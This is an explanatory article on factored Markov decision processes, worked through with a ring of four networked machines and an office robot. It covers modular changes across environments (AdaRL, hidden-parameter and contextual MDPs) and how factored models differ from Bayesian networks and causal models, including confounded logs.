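# Factored Markov decision processes and modular change across environments

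## What is a factored Markov decision process?

A factored Markov decision process is a mathematical model of a decision problem that unfolds over time. It describes the world with a list of variables (is machine 3 working? does the robot have the mail?) and gives each variable its own rule for how it changes from one moment to the next. Each rule depends on only a few of the variables. Researchers in planning and in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards, use these models because a single table covering every possible condition of the world soon becomes too large to write down or learn. Because the rules are separate, an agent that moves to a new setting where only one or two of them differ might re-estimate those and keep the rest.

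### Markov decision processes

*Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2003) defines an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. A state s is a full description of the system at one moment, and an action a is something the agent can do in that state. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the system moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The reward function R(s, a) gives the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s.

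"Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the present state, the past adds nothing to a prediction of the future. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, point out that this is a feature of the model and not of the system. If tomorrow's weather depends on the last two days, a modeller can make the assumption hold by including both days in the state, which makes the state larger.

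A policy π is a rule that picks an action for every state. Its value function is the total reward the agent can expect from a given starting state, with later rewards counting for less:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting in s and following π

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of an immediate one. The best achievable values V* satisfy the Bellman equation,

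V*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

so a state is worth the reward for the best action plus the discounted average worth of wherever that action leads.

Often the agent cannot see the state. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds a set of signals and an observation function O(o | a, s′), the probability of receiving signal o after action a has led to state s′. Boutilier and colleagues illustrate this with an office robot that checks for mail. In the mailroom its sensor detects waiting mail with probability 0.92 and gives a false alarm with probability 0.05; anywhere else it always reports "no mail". Since one reading can mislead, the agent keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to every state, and revises it after each step:

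b′(s′) ∝ O(o | a, s′) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The symbol ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so they add up to 1. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which the signal is the state itself.

### One rule for each variable

These definitions don't require a state to have any internal structure. A state could be just a label, such as number 117 out of 400. In practice, people describe states by features, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features. For example, n yes-or-no features give 2ⁿ states. For each action, a full transition table needs a row for every state and a column for every possible next state.

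A factored MDP uses the features directly. The state is a list s = (x₁, …, xₙ), and the transition probability is a product with one factor for each state variable:

P(s′ | s, a) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ′ | pa(xᵢ′), a)

The expression pa(xᵢ′) stands for the parents of variable i, the few variables on which its next value directly depends. The reward splits too, into a sum:

R(s, a) = Σⱼ Rⱼ(uⱼ, a)

where uⱼ is the small group of variables that matter to reward term j. Each factor P(xᵢ′ | pa(xᵢ′), a) and each term Rⱼ is a module, a part that a modeller can specify without mentioning the others.

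Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, give the same definition with an explicit limit on the size of each module. If each module has at most ζ inputs, and each input has at most K possible values, then each module has to cover at most K^ζ input combinations, however many variables the system contains. Their example is a long production line in which only a machine's direct neighbours can influence it within a single time step.

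Such a model is usually drawn as a dynamic Bayesian network (DBN), a graph with two columns of nodes. The left column holds the variables now, and the right column holds the same variables one step later. Arrows run from each variable's parents on the left to its next value on the right. Each node on the right has a table of probabilities, with one row for each combination of its parents' values. Two columns are enough because the same rules apply at every step. The modeller either draws one network for each action or adds the action as a further input. The arrows show which variables help to predict which, but they don't necessarily represent causes.

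A missing arrow means that one variable does not directly affect another within a single step, but it may still affect it indirectly over several steps. Guestrin and colleagues describe a factory in which the quality of a cell's output depends directly on that cell and on the parts its neighbours supply. A fault early in the line can eventually ruin the whole factory's output because it passes from neighbour to neighbour.

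### Four machines in a ring

The standard example of a factored MDP is a computer network with one administrator. Guestrin and colleagues work through it in detail, and Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025) still call it the classic example in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*. Four machines form a one-way ring in which machine 1 affects machine 2, 2 affects 3, 3 affects 4, and 4 affects 1. Each machine is either working or down. At every step the administrator can reboot one machine or do nothing, which makes five actions, and earns money for each machine that works.

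The next condition of a machine has two parents, its own present condition and that of its predecessor in the ring. The module for machine i is this table:

| Machine i now | Predecessor now | Chance that i works next, without a reboot of i | Chance after a reboot of i |
|---|---|---|---|
| working | working | 0.95 | 1 |
| working | down | 0.475 | 1 |
| down | working | 0.0475 | 1 |
| down | down | 0.0238 | 1 |

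A working machine with a working predecessor has a 95 per cent chance of continuing to work. If the predecessor has failed, that chance halves. If the machine itself is down, its chance of working next is a twentieth of what it would be if it were up, so failures tend to last until someone reboots the machine.

Suppose machine 3 is down, the others work, and the administrator does nothing. The probability that all four machines work at the next step is the product of one entry from each module. Machines 1 and 2 contribute 0.95 each. Machine 3 is down but its predecessor works, so it contributes 0.0475. Machine 4 works but its predecessor is down, so it contributes 0.475.

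0.95 × 0.95 × 0.0475 × 0.475 ≈ 0.020

If the administrator reboots machine 3, that action changes one module. The third factor becomes 1, the other three stay the same, and the product rises to about 0.43.

The reward splits in the same way. If each working machine earns one unit of money, the expected reward at the next step is the sum of the four machines' chances of working, which can be computed without listing the 16 joint outcomes. Doing nothing gives 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.0475 + 0.475, or about 2.42. Rebooting machine 3 gives about 3.38. Rebooting machine 4, which still works but is at risk from its failed neighbour, gives about 2.95.

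The factored model has far fewer free parameters than the undivided table. These are the probabilities a modeller must supply; the rest follow because each row sums to 1. For the action "do nothing", the undivided table has 16 rows, one for each present state, and each row has 15 free parameters, for a total of 240. The factored model has four modules with four rows each, and each row has one free parameter, for a total of 16. With 20 machines, the undivided table has 2²⁰ × (2²⁰ − 1) free parameters, about 10¹², while the factored model has 80. Each additional machine roughly quadruples the number in the undivided table and adds four to the number in the factored model.

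This count assumes that each machine can have its own table. In the example, all four machines use the same table, so a modeller who knew that would need only four numbers in total.

### What the compact form assumes

Two assumptions produce these savings. The first is that the next values of the variables are independent of each other given the current state and the action. This alone permits the product formula, and it would reduce the 20-machine network from a trillion numbers to 20 × 2²⁰, about 21 million, even if every machine could depend on all 20. The second is that each variable has few parents, which reduces the count to 80. In general, as Boutilier and colleagues note, n yes-or-no variables with at most k parents each need no more than n × 2ᵏ probabilities.

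Their office robot example shows that the saving does not require every variable to be yes-or-no. The robot's state consists of its location (five values), the tidiness of a lab (five values) and four yes-or-no facts about mail and coffee, for 400 states in all. When the robot only moves from room to room, the full transition table has 159,600 free entries and the factored model has 48. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that this case is extreme, because the six variables do not affect one another. If the robot also delivers coffee whenever it reaches the office with some, whether it has coffee becomes linked to its location, and the state of the user's request depends on both. The tables together still have fewer than 150 entries.

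Independence given the current state is the easier assumption to break, because a single event can affect two variables in the same step, as when a power cut takes down several machines. In another version of the robot's world, the robot has a 0.3 chance of spilling its coffee as it leaves the hallway, and whenever it spills the coffee it has a 0.5 chance of losing the mail too. A robot that carries both therefore loses the mail with probability 0.15, and always together with the coffee. Multiplying the separate chances would put the probability of losing both at 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 instead of 0.15, and would give a 0.105 probability of losing the mail while keeping the coffee, which cannot happen.

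The remedy is an arrow inside the right-hand column of the network, from the coffee's next value to the mail's next value. The two factors become

P(coffee′ | s) × P(mail′ | coffee′, s)

and the rest of the product stays as it was. A modeller can also merge coffee and mail into one variable with four values. Both repairs cost something. A merged variable has a number of values exponential in the number of variables that went into it, and if same-step arrows link everything to everything, the factored model ends up as large as the table it replaced.

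Factoring therefore does not change which systems a model can describe. *Temporal Properties of Conditional Independence in Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2025) proves that a DBN over k yes-or-no variables is equivalent to a Markov chain (an MDP without actions or rewards) with 2ᵏ states. Conversely, any Markov chain with K states can be converted to a DBN over about log₂ K variables. But in that construction, each variable's next value depends on every current variable and on some of the other next values, so the DBN is no more compact than the chain. For example, we could number the 400 states of the robot's office in binary and treat each digit as a variable, but factoring only helps when the variables match the way the system actually divides.

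### Parents that matter only in some situations

A table with one row for each combination of parent values can still be wasteful. When the office robot tries to deliver coffee, the user's request for coffee has three parents: the robot's location, whether it has coffee, and whether a request is already open. That makes 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 rows. Yet Boutilier and colleagues observe that the rows fall into just three cases:

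- If a request is open and the robot is in the office with coffee, the request stays open with probability 0.05, the chance of a spill.
- If a request is open and either condition fails, it stays open for certain.
- If no request is open, a new one arrives with probability 0.2.

In the last case, the robot's location and whether it has coffee are irrelevant, although both are parents in the graph. This is called context-specific structure, where a parent matters only in some situations. The graph alone cannot represent this because an arrow is either present or absent, so modellers represent it inside the module by replacing the table with a decision tree or a short list of rules.

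Guestrin and colleagues use building a house as their example. If the plumbing or the electrical wiring is missing, the probability that the painting is finished at the next step is 0 whatever the agent does. If both are in place, the action "paint" succeeds with probability 0.95, so a single rule covers the only case where this probability is not zero. Rules can also describe rewards. One rule might add 100 when the plumbing is done, another might add 100 when the painting is done, and a third might subtract 10 for the effort of plumbing. The reward in any state is the sum of the values from the rules that apply.

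The ring network also has a little of this structure. In the table above, the reboot column contains only 1s, so when the administrator reboots machine 3, whether it works at the next step does not depend on its own current condition or its predecessor's.

Context-specific structure also stops the number of parents from growing as a modeller adds actions. Suppose one action can switch a variable on only when X holds, and another can do so only when Z holds. A single table for both actions must list both X and Z in every row, but a tree that first branches on the action needs only X in one branch and only Z in the other.

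### Splitting the observations

An observation function can divide along the same lines. If the signal is a list o = (o₁, …, oₘ), then

O(o | a, s′) = ∏ⱼ P(oⱼ | pa(oⱼ), a)

and each part of the signal has its own module and its own few parents. In the formulation of *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs* (2018), every action has one network that contains the current state variables, the next state variables and the observation variables, and arrows may enter an observation but never leave it. A signal carries information about the state and has no effect on it. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) likewise treats the observation model as something to compress by the same method as the transitions.

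Boutilier and Poole's *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes using Compact Representations* gives a module of this kind for a robot that checks whether a user wants coffee. The signal's only parent is whether the user wants coffee. The robot receives "yes" with probability 0.8 if they do and 0.1 if they don't. The state also includes rain, the robot's umbrella and whether the robot is wet, but the module doesn't include them. A robot that starts out 50 per cent confident that the user wants coffee should move to about 89 per cent after a "yes" and about 18 per cent after a "no".

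In the ring network, suppose the administrator cannot inspect the machines and sees only four status lights, each of which sometimes shows the wrong colour. An undivided observation function has 16 rows, one for each state, with 15 free numbers in each, or 240 in total. If each light depends only on its own machine, the factored version has two numbers per light, or eight in total. A fault in machine 2's light would then change two of those eight numbers and none of the rules for the machines.

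The agent's belief still assigns a probability to every joint state, of which there are 16 here and about a million for 20 machines, so compact modules alone do not keep the agent's computation small.

### Origin and current form

The two-column network comes from *A Model for Reasoning About Persistence and Causation* (Dean and Kanazawa, 1989), which aimed to combine knowledge about causes and effects with knowledge about how long facts tend to stay true. It did not include rewards or a search for a best policy. Guestrin and colleagues credit the idea of representing a large MDP this way to *Exploiting Structure in Policy Construction* (Boutilier, Dearden and Goldszmidt, 1995), which introduced an algorithm that finds optimal policies without listing every state. The fuller journal version, *Stochastic Dynamic Programming with Factored Representations* (Boutilier, Dearden and Goldszmidt,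 2000), used DBNs with decision trees for the effects of actions and further trees for the rewards. It reported large savings on some planning problems and identified others where the method does poorly. Exact planning may remain intractable because even a small model can have a value function that differs from state to state.

The definition has barely changed since. What goes inside a module has. A probability table cannot take a continuous quantity such as temperature as a parent unless someone first cuts it into intervals, and the table grows quickly as parents are added. Briglia, Mariani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Bayesian Networks for Modular and Scalable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, keep the graph and the product formula and let each module be a table, a simple statistical formula or a neural network, with different kinds side by side in one model. They assume that the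 graph is already known and that the data record every variable. Under those conditions the measure of fit to the data, the log-likelihood, is a sum with one term for each module:

log P(data) = Σᵢ (fit of module i to its own inputs and outputs)

Each module's parameters appear only in that module's term, so an engineer can refit or replace the module for machine 3 without changing the others.

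## How does a factored model describe a change between environments?

Suppose a company has two offices, each with the same ring of four machines. The second office differs from the first in three ways:

- Machine 3 is less reliable. When it and its predecessor both work, its chance of working at the next step is 0.80 instead of 0.95.
- Machine 2's warning light gives more false alarms. When the machine is working, the light shows red 20 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.
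- Machine 4 pays double. It earns two units of money for each step it works, instead of one.

Each of the two offices is an environment, meaning one fixed setting of every module in the model. Many papers call an environment a domain. The environments an agent has trained in are its source environments, and the new one is the target environment.

Each of the three differences changes one number in one module, but many more in an undivided model. The undivided table for "do nothing" has 16 rows and 16 columns, or 256 entries. Machine 3's new number applies to the four rows where machines 2 and 3 both work, one for each combination of conditions of machines 1 and 4. Every entry in these rows is a product of four factors, one of which is machine 3's chance of working (0.95 before, 0.80 now) or of failing (0.05 before, 0.20 now). The other three factors are never zero, because no probability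 under "do nothing" is 0 or 1 in the table that Guestrin and colleagues give for this ring. All 16 entries in each of the four rows therefore change, for a total of 64.

For example, if all four machines work now, the chance that they all work at the next step falls from about 0.81 to about 0.69. The chance that only machine 3 fails rises from about 0.04 to about 0.17.

| Difference | Module that changes | Numbers changed in the factored model | Entries changed in the undivided model |
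|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 3 less reliable | rule for machine 3's next condition | 1 | 64 of 256 ("do nothing" table) |
| Light 2 gives more false alarms | rule for light 2 | 1 | 128 of 256 (table of light patterns) |
| Machine 4 pays double | reward term for machine 4 | 1 | 8 of 16 (reward for each state) |

The 64 changed entries all follow from one edit, which multiplies half of them by 0.80/0.95 and the other half by 4. The undivided table doesn't record this pattern, so an agent that stores only the table would have to re-estimate the entries one by one. In a ring of 20 machines, the same edit would still change only one number in the factored model, but it would change a quarter of the undivided table, or about 275 billion entries.

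### The general equations

Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *AdaRL*, give a general form for changes like these. AdaRL is a method for carrying a policy over to a new environment by estimating only what differs there. Its model has one function for each state variable, one for the observation and one for the reward. In environment k,

sᵢ,ₜ = fᵢ( c(s→sᵢ) ⊙ sₜ₋₁, c(a→sᵢ) · aₜ₋₁, c(θ→sᵢ) ⊙ θₖˢ, εˢᵢ,ₜ )

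oₜ = g( c(s→o) ⊙ sₜ, c(θ→o) · θₖᵒ, εᵒₜ )

rₜ = h( c(s→r) ⊙ sₜ₋₁, c(a→r) · aₜ₋₁, c(θ→r) · θₖʳ, εʳₜ )

The symbols mean the following:

- As before, s is the state, a the action, o the signal (an image, for instance) and r the reward. The subscripts in sᵢ,ₜ pick out the i-th state variable at step t.
- fᵢ, g and h are the functions that produce the next value of variable i, the observation and the reward. They are the same in every environment.
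- Each ε is random noise, independent from step to step. It makes the outcome a matter of chance.
- Each c is a mask, a list of zeros and ones (or a single zero or one) that encodes the edges of the graph. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so a 0 in the mask removes an input and a 1 keeps it. The masks are also the same in every environment.
- θₖˢ, θₖᵒ and θₖʳ are the change factors for the dynamics, the observation and the reward. They are short lists of numbers that stay constant within environment k and may differ between environments.

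If the agent sees the state directly, the second equation drops out.

Machine 3's parents are machines 2 and 3, so c(s→s₃) is (0, 1, 1, 0). The noise can be a random number between 0 and 1, with f₃ returning "working" whenever that number is below the relevant entry in machine 3's table. The change factor θˢ is then the entry that differs between the offices, 0.95 in one and 0.80 in the other. The mask on θˢ is 1 for machine 3 and 0 for the other machines, so θˢ can alter only machine 3's rule. Similarly, θᵒ goes from 0.05 to 0.20 and θʳ from 1 to 2.

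The equations are coarser than the model of the ring in one respect. They split the transitions by variable, but use one function for the whole observation and another for the whole reward. From a difference in θᵒ, a modeller could therefore tell that the fault was in the lights, but not that it was in light 2. To identify the faulty light, the modeller would have to split g into one function per light.

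### Gravity, colours and scoring rules

Huang and colleagues apply the equations to two simple games. In Cartpole, a pole stands on a cart, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. The state has four variables: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The source environments have gravity of 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40. The target has gravity of either 15, inside that range, or 55, outside it.

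Gravity belongs in θˢ, because it affects how the state moves. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, write out the game's equations, which show exactly where it enters. With τ for the length of a time step,

next position = position + τ × velocity

next angle = angle + τ × angular velocity

The updates for position and angle do not contain gravity. The two velocities change by τ times an acceleration, and both accelerations depend on gravity. The mask on gravity is therefore (0, 1, 0, 1), with the variables ordered as position, velocity, angle, angular velocity. A change in gravity changes both velocity modules, but one new number can describe it because both modules take the same component of θˢ as input. That number need not be in physical units. Huang and colleagues did not give their model the true gravity values, and the θˢ it learned was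 roughly a linear function of them.

The other game is Pong, a two-dimensional table tennis in which the agent moves a paddle to hit a ball. The source environments use either the original colours, a green background or a red one, and the targets use yellow or white. Colour belongs in θᵒ because it changes only the images, not how the ball and paddle move. Huang and colleagues represent this change factor with three numbers.

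Scoring rules belong in θʳ. Let d be the distance from the paddle's centre to the point where the ball hits it, and let L be half the paddle's length. One group of environments gives a reward of k₁d/L, with a different k₁ in each environment. With k₁ = 0.5, a hit at the edge earns 0.5 and a hit in the centre earns nothing. Another group uses k₂L/(d + 3L), which gives more for hits near the centre. With k₂ = 4, a hit in the centre earns about 1.33 and a hit at the edge earns 1.

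Which change factor a difference belongs to can depend on how the state variables are defined. Huang and colleagues also rotate the Pong screen by 90, 180 or 270 degrees and count this as a change in dynamics, although one could just as well say that only the picture has turned. If the state variables are positions on the screen, a quarter turn makes the paddle move sideways instead of up and down, so the dynamics change. If they are positions on the table, the dynamics stay the same and only the observation function changes. Whether a change is small in a factored model therefore depends partly on the modeller's choice of variables.

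### Switching an edge off

A change factor can also remove a dependence. Suppose a third office has no cable between machines 2 and 3, so a failure of machine 2 does machine 3 no harm. Let w be a component of θˢ that measures the strength of this link, and suppose that whenever machine 2 is down,

chance that machine 3 works next = (its chance if machine 2 were working) × (1 − w/2)

With w = 1, a failed predecessor halves the chance, as in the original table. With w = 0, the condition of machine 2 makes no difference, so the edge from machine 2 to machine 3 is effectively gone. The mask still has a 1 for that edge because all environments share the same mask. Huang and colleagues explain that the masks must include any edge present in at least one environment, and that θ can then switch it off in the others.

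Changing θ cannot add a connection that the mask leaves out. Suppose a fourth office has a cable from machine 1 straight to machine 3. The mask for machine 3 has a 0 in machine 1's place, so the model multiplies machine 1's condition by 0 before passing it to f₃. The function receives the same input whether machine 1 works or not, and no value of θ can restore the missing information. *Factored Adaptation for Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which extends the equations to change factors that vary over time, acknowledges this limit. An agent that learned its masks from source environments without the extra cable would have to revise the graph.

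A modeller could avoid the problem by setting every mask entry to 1, but then every module would depend on every variable and the savings would disappear. Even a careful shared graph can be denser than any single environment requires. If ten offices each connected machine 3 to a different predecessor, the shared graph would give it 11 parents, counting itself, and a full table would need 2,048 rows. Any one office needs four. (A decision tree that branched on the office first would avoid most of this.)

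### Describing every change with one context

Another approach gives each environment a single label or vector and lets the whole model depend on it. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) defines a contextual MDP as a function that maps a context c to a complete MDP. The states and actions are the same for every c, but the transition probabilities, rewards and starting conditions may differ. The paper's main example is a website whose visitors behave differently depending on age, location or device.

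This definition is very general because it does not require the MDPs for different contexts to have anything else in common, so data from one context need not help with another. Hallak and colleagues note that if there are K contexts and the agent can see which one it is in, without further assumptions it can simply learn K different models.

They also argue against making the context part of the state. A visitor's age does not change during a visit, so the larger table would consist of separate blocks with no transitions between them. In the ring, adding "which office" as a variable would double the number of states to 32 and produce a table of 1,024 entries, half of them zero, whereas two separate tables have 512 in total. This objection is much weaker for a factored model. If the offices differ only in machine 3, a modeller can make the office a parent of machine 3 alone, which adds four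 rows to one module. Feng and colleagues treat change factors this way, as possible parents of each state variable.

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris assume more about how environments are related. In their hidden-parameter MDP, the transition function is T(s′ | s, a, θ_b), where b is an instance of the task and θ_b is a short list of numbers that the agent cannot see and that stay fixed throughout the instance. Their example is an agent that swings bats of various lengths and weights. A bat's length affects the swing smoothly, so practice with several bats should help with a new one, for which the agent has to work out only a few numbers.

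In the original definition, the reward is the same in every instance. *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs* (Perez, Such and Karaletsos, 2020) lets the hidden parameters affect the reward as well. *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) applies the general approach by estimating the hidden parameters from the agent's recent history and feeding the estimates into the transition model, the policy and the value estimate.

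Huang and colleagues object that methods of this kind treat all changes as a black box. That is fair to the definition, since T(s′ | s, a, θ_b) leaves open which state variables θ_b affects. It is less fair to the model that Doshi-Velez and Konidaris actually fitted, in which

change in sᵢ = Σⱼ zⱼ wⱼ fⱼ(s) + noise

Here wⱼ is the value of hidden parameter j in the current instance, fⱼ is a learned function, and zⱼ is 0 or 1. Each state variable and action has its own z's and f's, so the z's serve the same purpose as AdaRL's masks on θ. When Doshi-Velez and Konidaris varied the pole's mass and length in Cartpole, their method found in all five runs that the rules for position and angle were the same in every instance, as the game's equations imply. Their model has no mask on the state, because each fⱼ takes the whole state as input.

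### What the factored form adds

A single context vector can describe every family of environments that the factored form can, because we can join θˢ, θᵒ and θʳ into one vector and give it to every function. (If the agent doesn't see the state, the context has to select a POMDP.) Conversely, a contextual MDP fits the factored equations with every mask entry set to 1, as long as the next values of the variables are independent given the current state and action. The factored form adds restrictions on where each change can enter.

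The two offices show why these restrictions are useful. A context of one number, 0 for the first office and 1 for the second, can fit both perfectly. But suppose another office has the unreliable machine 3, a good light and ordinary pay. A context of 1 gets the machine right but the light and pay wrong, and a context of 0 does the opposite. With separate change factors, the agent can combine the second office's θˢ with the first office's θᵒ and θʳ.

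Three modules with two versions each make eight possible environments, and ten such modules make 1,024. A contextual MDP with no further assumptions needs a separate model for each environment, while a factored model needs only the two versions of each module, which is 20 module versions in the larger case. The factored approach works only if the agent has encountered each version in some environment and can fit the modules separately from its data.

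Some methods use a coarser division and gain part of this benefit. Perez and colleagues tried a version of their model with separate hidden parameters for the agent's properties, its surroundings and its goal. They report that their approach generalises within a single episode to new combinations of dynamics and reward. In *ConTraIRL*, Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) split the context into a dynamics factor, such as friction, and a goal factor, such as a target speed. Each target environment pairs a dynamics setting and a goal that both appear in the source environments, but never together. They warn that a reward model trained without separating the two factors may learn dependencies that hold only for the pairings in its training data.

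A context vector that isn't explicitly divided into factors can still turn out well organised. Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, trained a model to infer the context from an agent's experience, and one dimension of the inferred context encoded gravity. Changing that dimension altered the model's predictions in physically plausible ways. This result is encouraging, but using a single context vector doesn't guarantee that it will be organised this way.

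A single context also has an advantage when changes occur together. Hallak and colleagues point out that in a contextual MDP, determining one transition determines all the others. If every old office had an unreliable machine 3, a bad light and double pay, an administrator who noticed the machine's failures could infer the bad light and double pay. AdaRL's masks can represent a common cause within the dynamics, as they do for gravity. But AdaRL has separate change factors for dynamics and reward, so the agent would have to estimate the effects on each separately. *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) divides its hidden context into a part for transitions and a part for rewards, but allows the two parts to overlap.

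## How does a factored MDP differ from a Bayesian network and from a causal model?

Bayesian networks, factored MDPs and causal models all multiply small modules together along a graph. They can look identical when written down, but they support different conclusions. In the ring network, for example, machine 3's module has an arrow from machine 2. The kind of model determines whether an administrator can infer from that arrow that keeping machine 2 running will make machine 3 fail less often.

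### One product formula, several kinds of model

A Bayesian network consists of a list of variables, a directed graph without cycles, and a probability table for each variable given its parents. The product of the tables is the joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of values:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | pa(xᵢ))

We can use the joint distribution to compute the probability of any event given any other, including a cause given its effect. Suppose machine 3 is working and there is a 10 per cent chance that machine 2 is down. Machine 3 then fails with probability 0.525 if machine 2 is down and 0.05 if machine 2 is working. If machine 3 fails, the chance that machine 2 was down rises to about 54 per cent.

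A factored MDP adds actions, rewards and repeated steps to a Bayesian network. The actions are inputs without probability tables of their own. A planner can use the model to compute what follows each listed action and search for the best policy. Given a policy and a starting distribution, the factored MDP becomes an ordinary Bayesian network over the whole history of states and actions.

In a causal Bayesian network, the arrows run from direct causes to their effects. These causal arrows let us compute what happens when someone sets a variable X to a value x from outside, which Judea Pearl writes as do(X = x). *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) gives the method, in which we delete the table for X, fix X at x, and keep every other table.

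P(v | do(X = x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | pa(vᵢ)), taken over every variable except X

A failure of machine 3 is evidence about whether machine 2 was down. But if someone switches machine 3 off by hand, its table no longer applies, and the chance that machine 2 was down stays at 10 per cent.

A structural causal model goes further by defining each variable as a function of its parents and of unobserved background variables, and it includes a probability distribution over the background variables (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026, *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*). AdaRL's equations have this form, with the noise terms ε as background variables.

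The functions support counterfactuals, which are questions about what would have happened in a case whose actual outcome we know. Suppose machine 2 was down and machine 3, which had been working, failed. Would machine 3 have kept working if machine 2 had been up? Schulte and Poupart describe three steps for answering such questions: use the known outcome to update beliefs about the noise, apply the intervention, and predict the result. As before, let the noise be a random number between 0 and 1, with machine 3 working whenever the number is below the table entry. Because machine 3 failed, the number was at least 0.475. If machine 2 had been up, machine 3 would have worked for any number below 0.95, so the probability that it would have kept working is 0.475/0.525, or about 90 per cent.

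The probability table does not determine this answer. Suppose machine 3 instead had two independent random numbers, one used when its predecessor works and the other when its predecessor is down. The table would be the same, but we could infer nothing about the unused number from the failure, and the answer would be 95 per cent. No experiment on the ring could distinguish these two versions, because they give the same probabilities under every intervention.

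| Model | What it contains | What we can compute from it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | variables, a graph, one probability table per variable | how likely one thing is, having seen another |
| Factored MDP | tables for next values, with actions as inputs; rewards; repeated steps | what follows each listed action, and which policy earns most |
| Causal Bayesian network | a Bayesian network whose arrows run from causes to effects | also the effect of setting any variable from outside |
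| Structural causal model | a function for each variable and a distribution over background variables | also what would have happened otherwise, given what did happen |

### Which way the arrows point

Data often cannot show which way an arrow should point. For any two variables,

P(x) P(y | x) = P(x, y) = P(y) P(x | y)

so a network with X → Y and a network with Y → X can encode exactly the same distribution. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent. With three variables, the chain X → Y → Z, the reversed chain X ← Y ← Z and the fork X ← Y → Z are all equivalent, because in each of them X and Z become independent once we know Y. The collider X → Y ← Z is different, because there X and Z start out independent and usually become dependent once we know Y.

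A factored MDP avoids much of this ambiguity because its data come in time order. An effect cannot precede its cause, so an arrow between machine 2 now and machine 3 at the next step can only point to machine 3.

Time order doesn't settle arrows within a step. For the office robot that can spill its coffee and lose its mail in the same step, the earlier repair was an arrow from the coffee's next value to the mail's. The opposite arrow fits equally well:

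| Arrow | Module for coffee | Module for mail |
|---|---|---|
| coffee → mail | spill: 0.3 | lost after a spill: 0.5; otherwise: 0 |
| mail → coffee | spill if the mail is lost: 1; if it is kept: about 0.18 | lost: 0.15 |

Either way, the robot loses both with probability 0.15, loses only the coffee with probability 0.15, and keeps both with probability 0.70. The two models have the same transition function, so they have the same best policy.

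Shorter time steps could settle the direction if the log showed the spill before the loss of the mail. Coarse steps can also make it hard to distinguish an action's effects from the conditions that preceded it. Schulte and Poupart discuss a driving log that gives braking and the car's own brake light the same time index. The light is an effect of braking, but in the log it appears to be part of the situation in which the driver decided to brake.

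Time order also does not rule out hidden common causes. Suppose the server room sometimes overheats, and machine 1 fails at once while machine 3, which has better ventilation, fails one step later. If nobody records the temperature, a model fitted to the data will have an arrow from machine 1 to machine 3. The arrow points forward in time and improves predictions, but giving machine 1 its own fan would not prevent machine 3 from failing.

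More data of the same kind would not remove these ambiguities. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove that causal inference without substantive assumptions is possible only in a "meager" (topologically negligible) set of structural causal models. In practice, a modeller has to add assumptions or experiments.

### When a log gives the effect of an action

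A planner needs to know what will happen if the agent takes action a in state s. A log shows what happened when someone took it. These can differ when a hidden variable u influenced both the choice of action and what came next. Such a variable is called a confounder. The formulas that da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give for rewards apply equally to next states:

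in the log: P(s′ | s, a) = Σᵤ P(s′ | s, a, u) P(u | s, a)

when the agent acts: P(s′ | s, do(a)) = Σᵤ P(s′ | s, a, u) P(u | s)

Only the last factor differs. In the log, the action is evidence about u because whoever chose it may have known u.

Here is a case in the ring. Machines 2 and 3 are both working, so machine 3's chance of working next is 0.95 if the administrator leaves it alone. Suppose this number is an average over two situations. On 10 per cent of steps, machine 3's fan is noisy, and the machine then has only a 0.5 chance of surviving without a reboot. On the other 90 per cent the fan is quiet and the machine always survives. A human operator can hear the fan and reboots machine 3 on four out of five noisy steps, but never on quiet ones. The log records the machines' conditions and the reboots, but not the noise. Over 1,000 such steps we would expect:

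| Fan | Steps | Rebooted | Left alone | Failures when left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quiet | 900 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| noisy | 100 | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| total, as the log shows it | 1,000 | 80 | 920 | 10 |

In the log, machine 3 fails on 10 of the 920 steps on which the operator leaves it alone, or about 1.1 per cent. If an agent left it alone on all 1,000 steps, the machine would fail on about 50, or 5 per cent. An agent trained on this log would underestimate the benefit of a reboot by a factor of more than four, and a longer log would make it more confident in that wrong estimate.

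If the log included the noise, the agent could correct the estimate by back-door adjustment, which weights the failure rate in each situation by how often that situation occurs. When left alone, the machine failed on none of the quiet steps and 10 of the 20 noisy ones, so the corrected rate is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 per cent. This adjustment would not work if the operator had rebooted on every noisy step, because the log would then contain no case of a noisy machine left alone.

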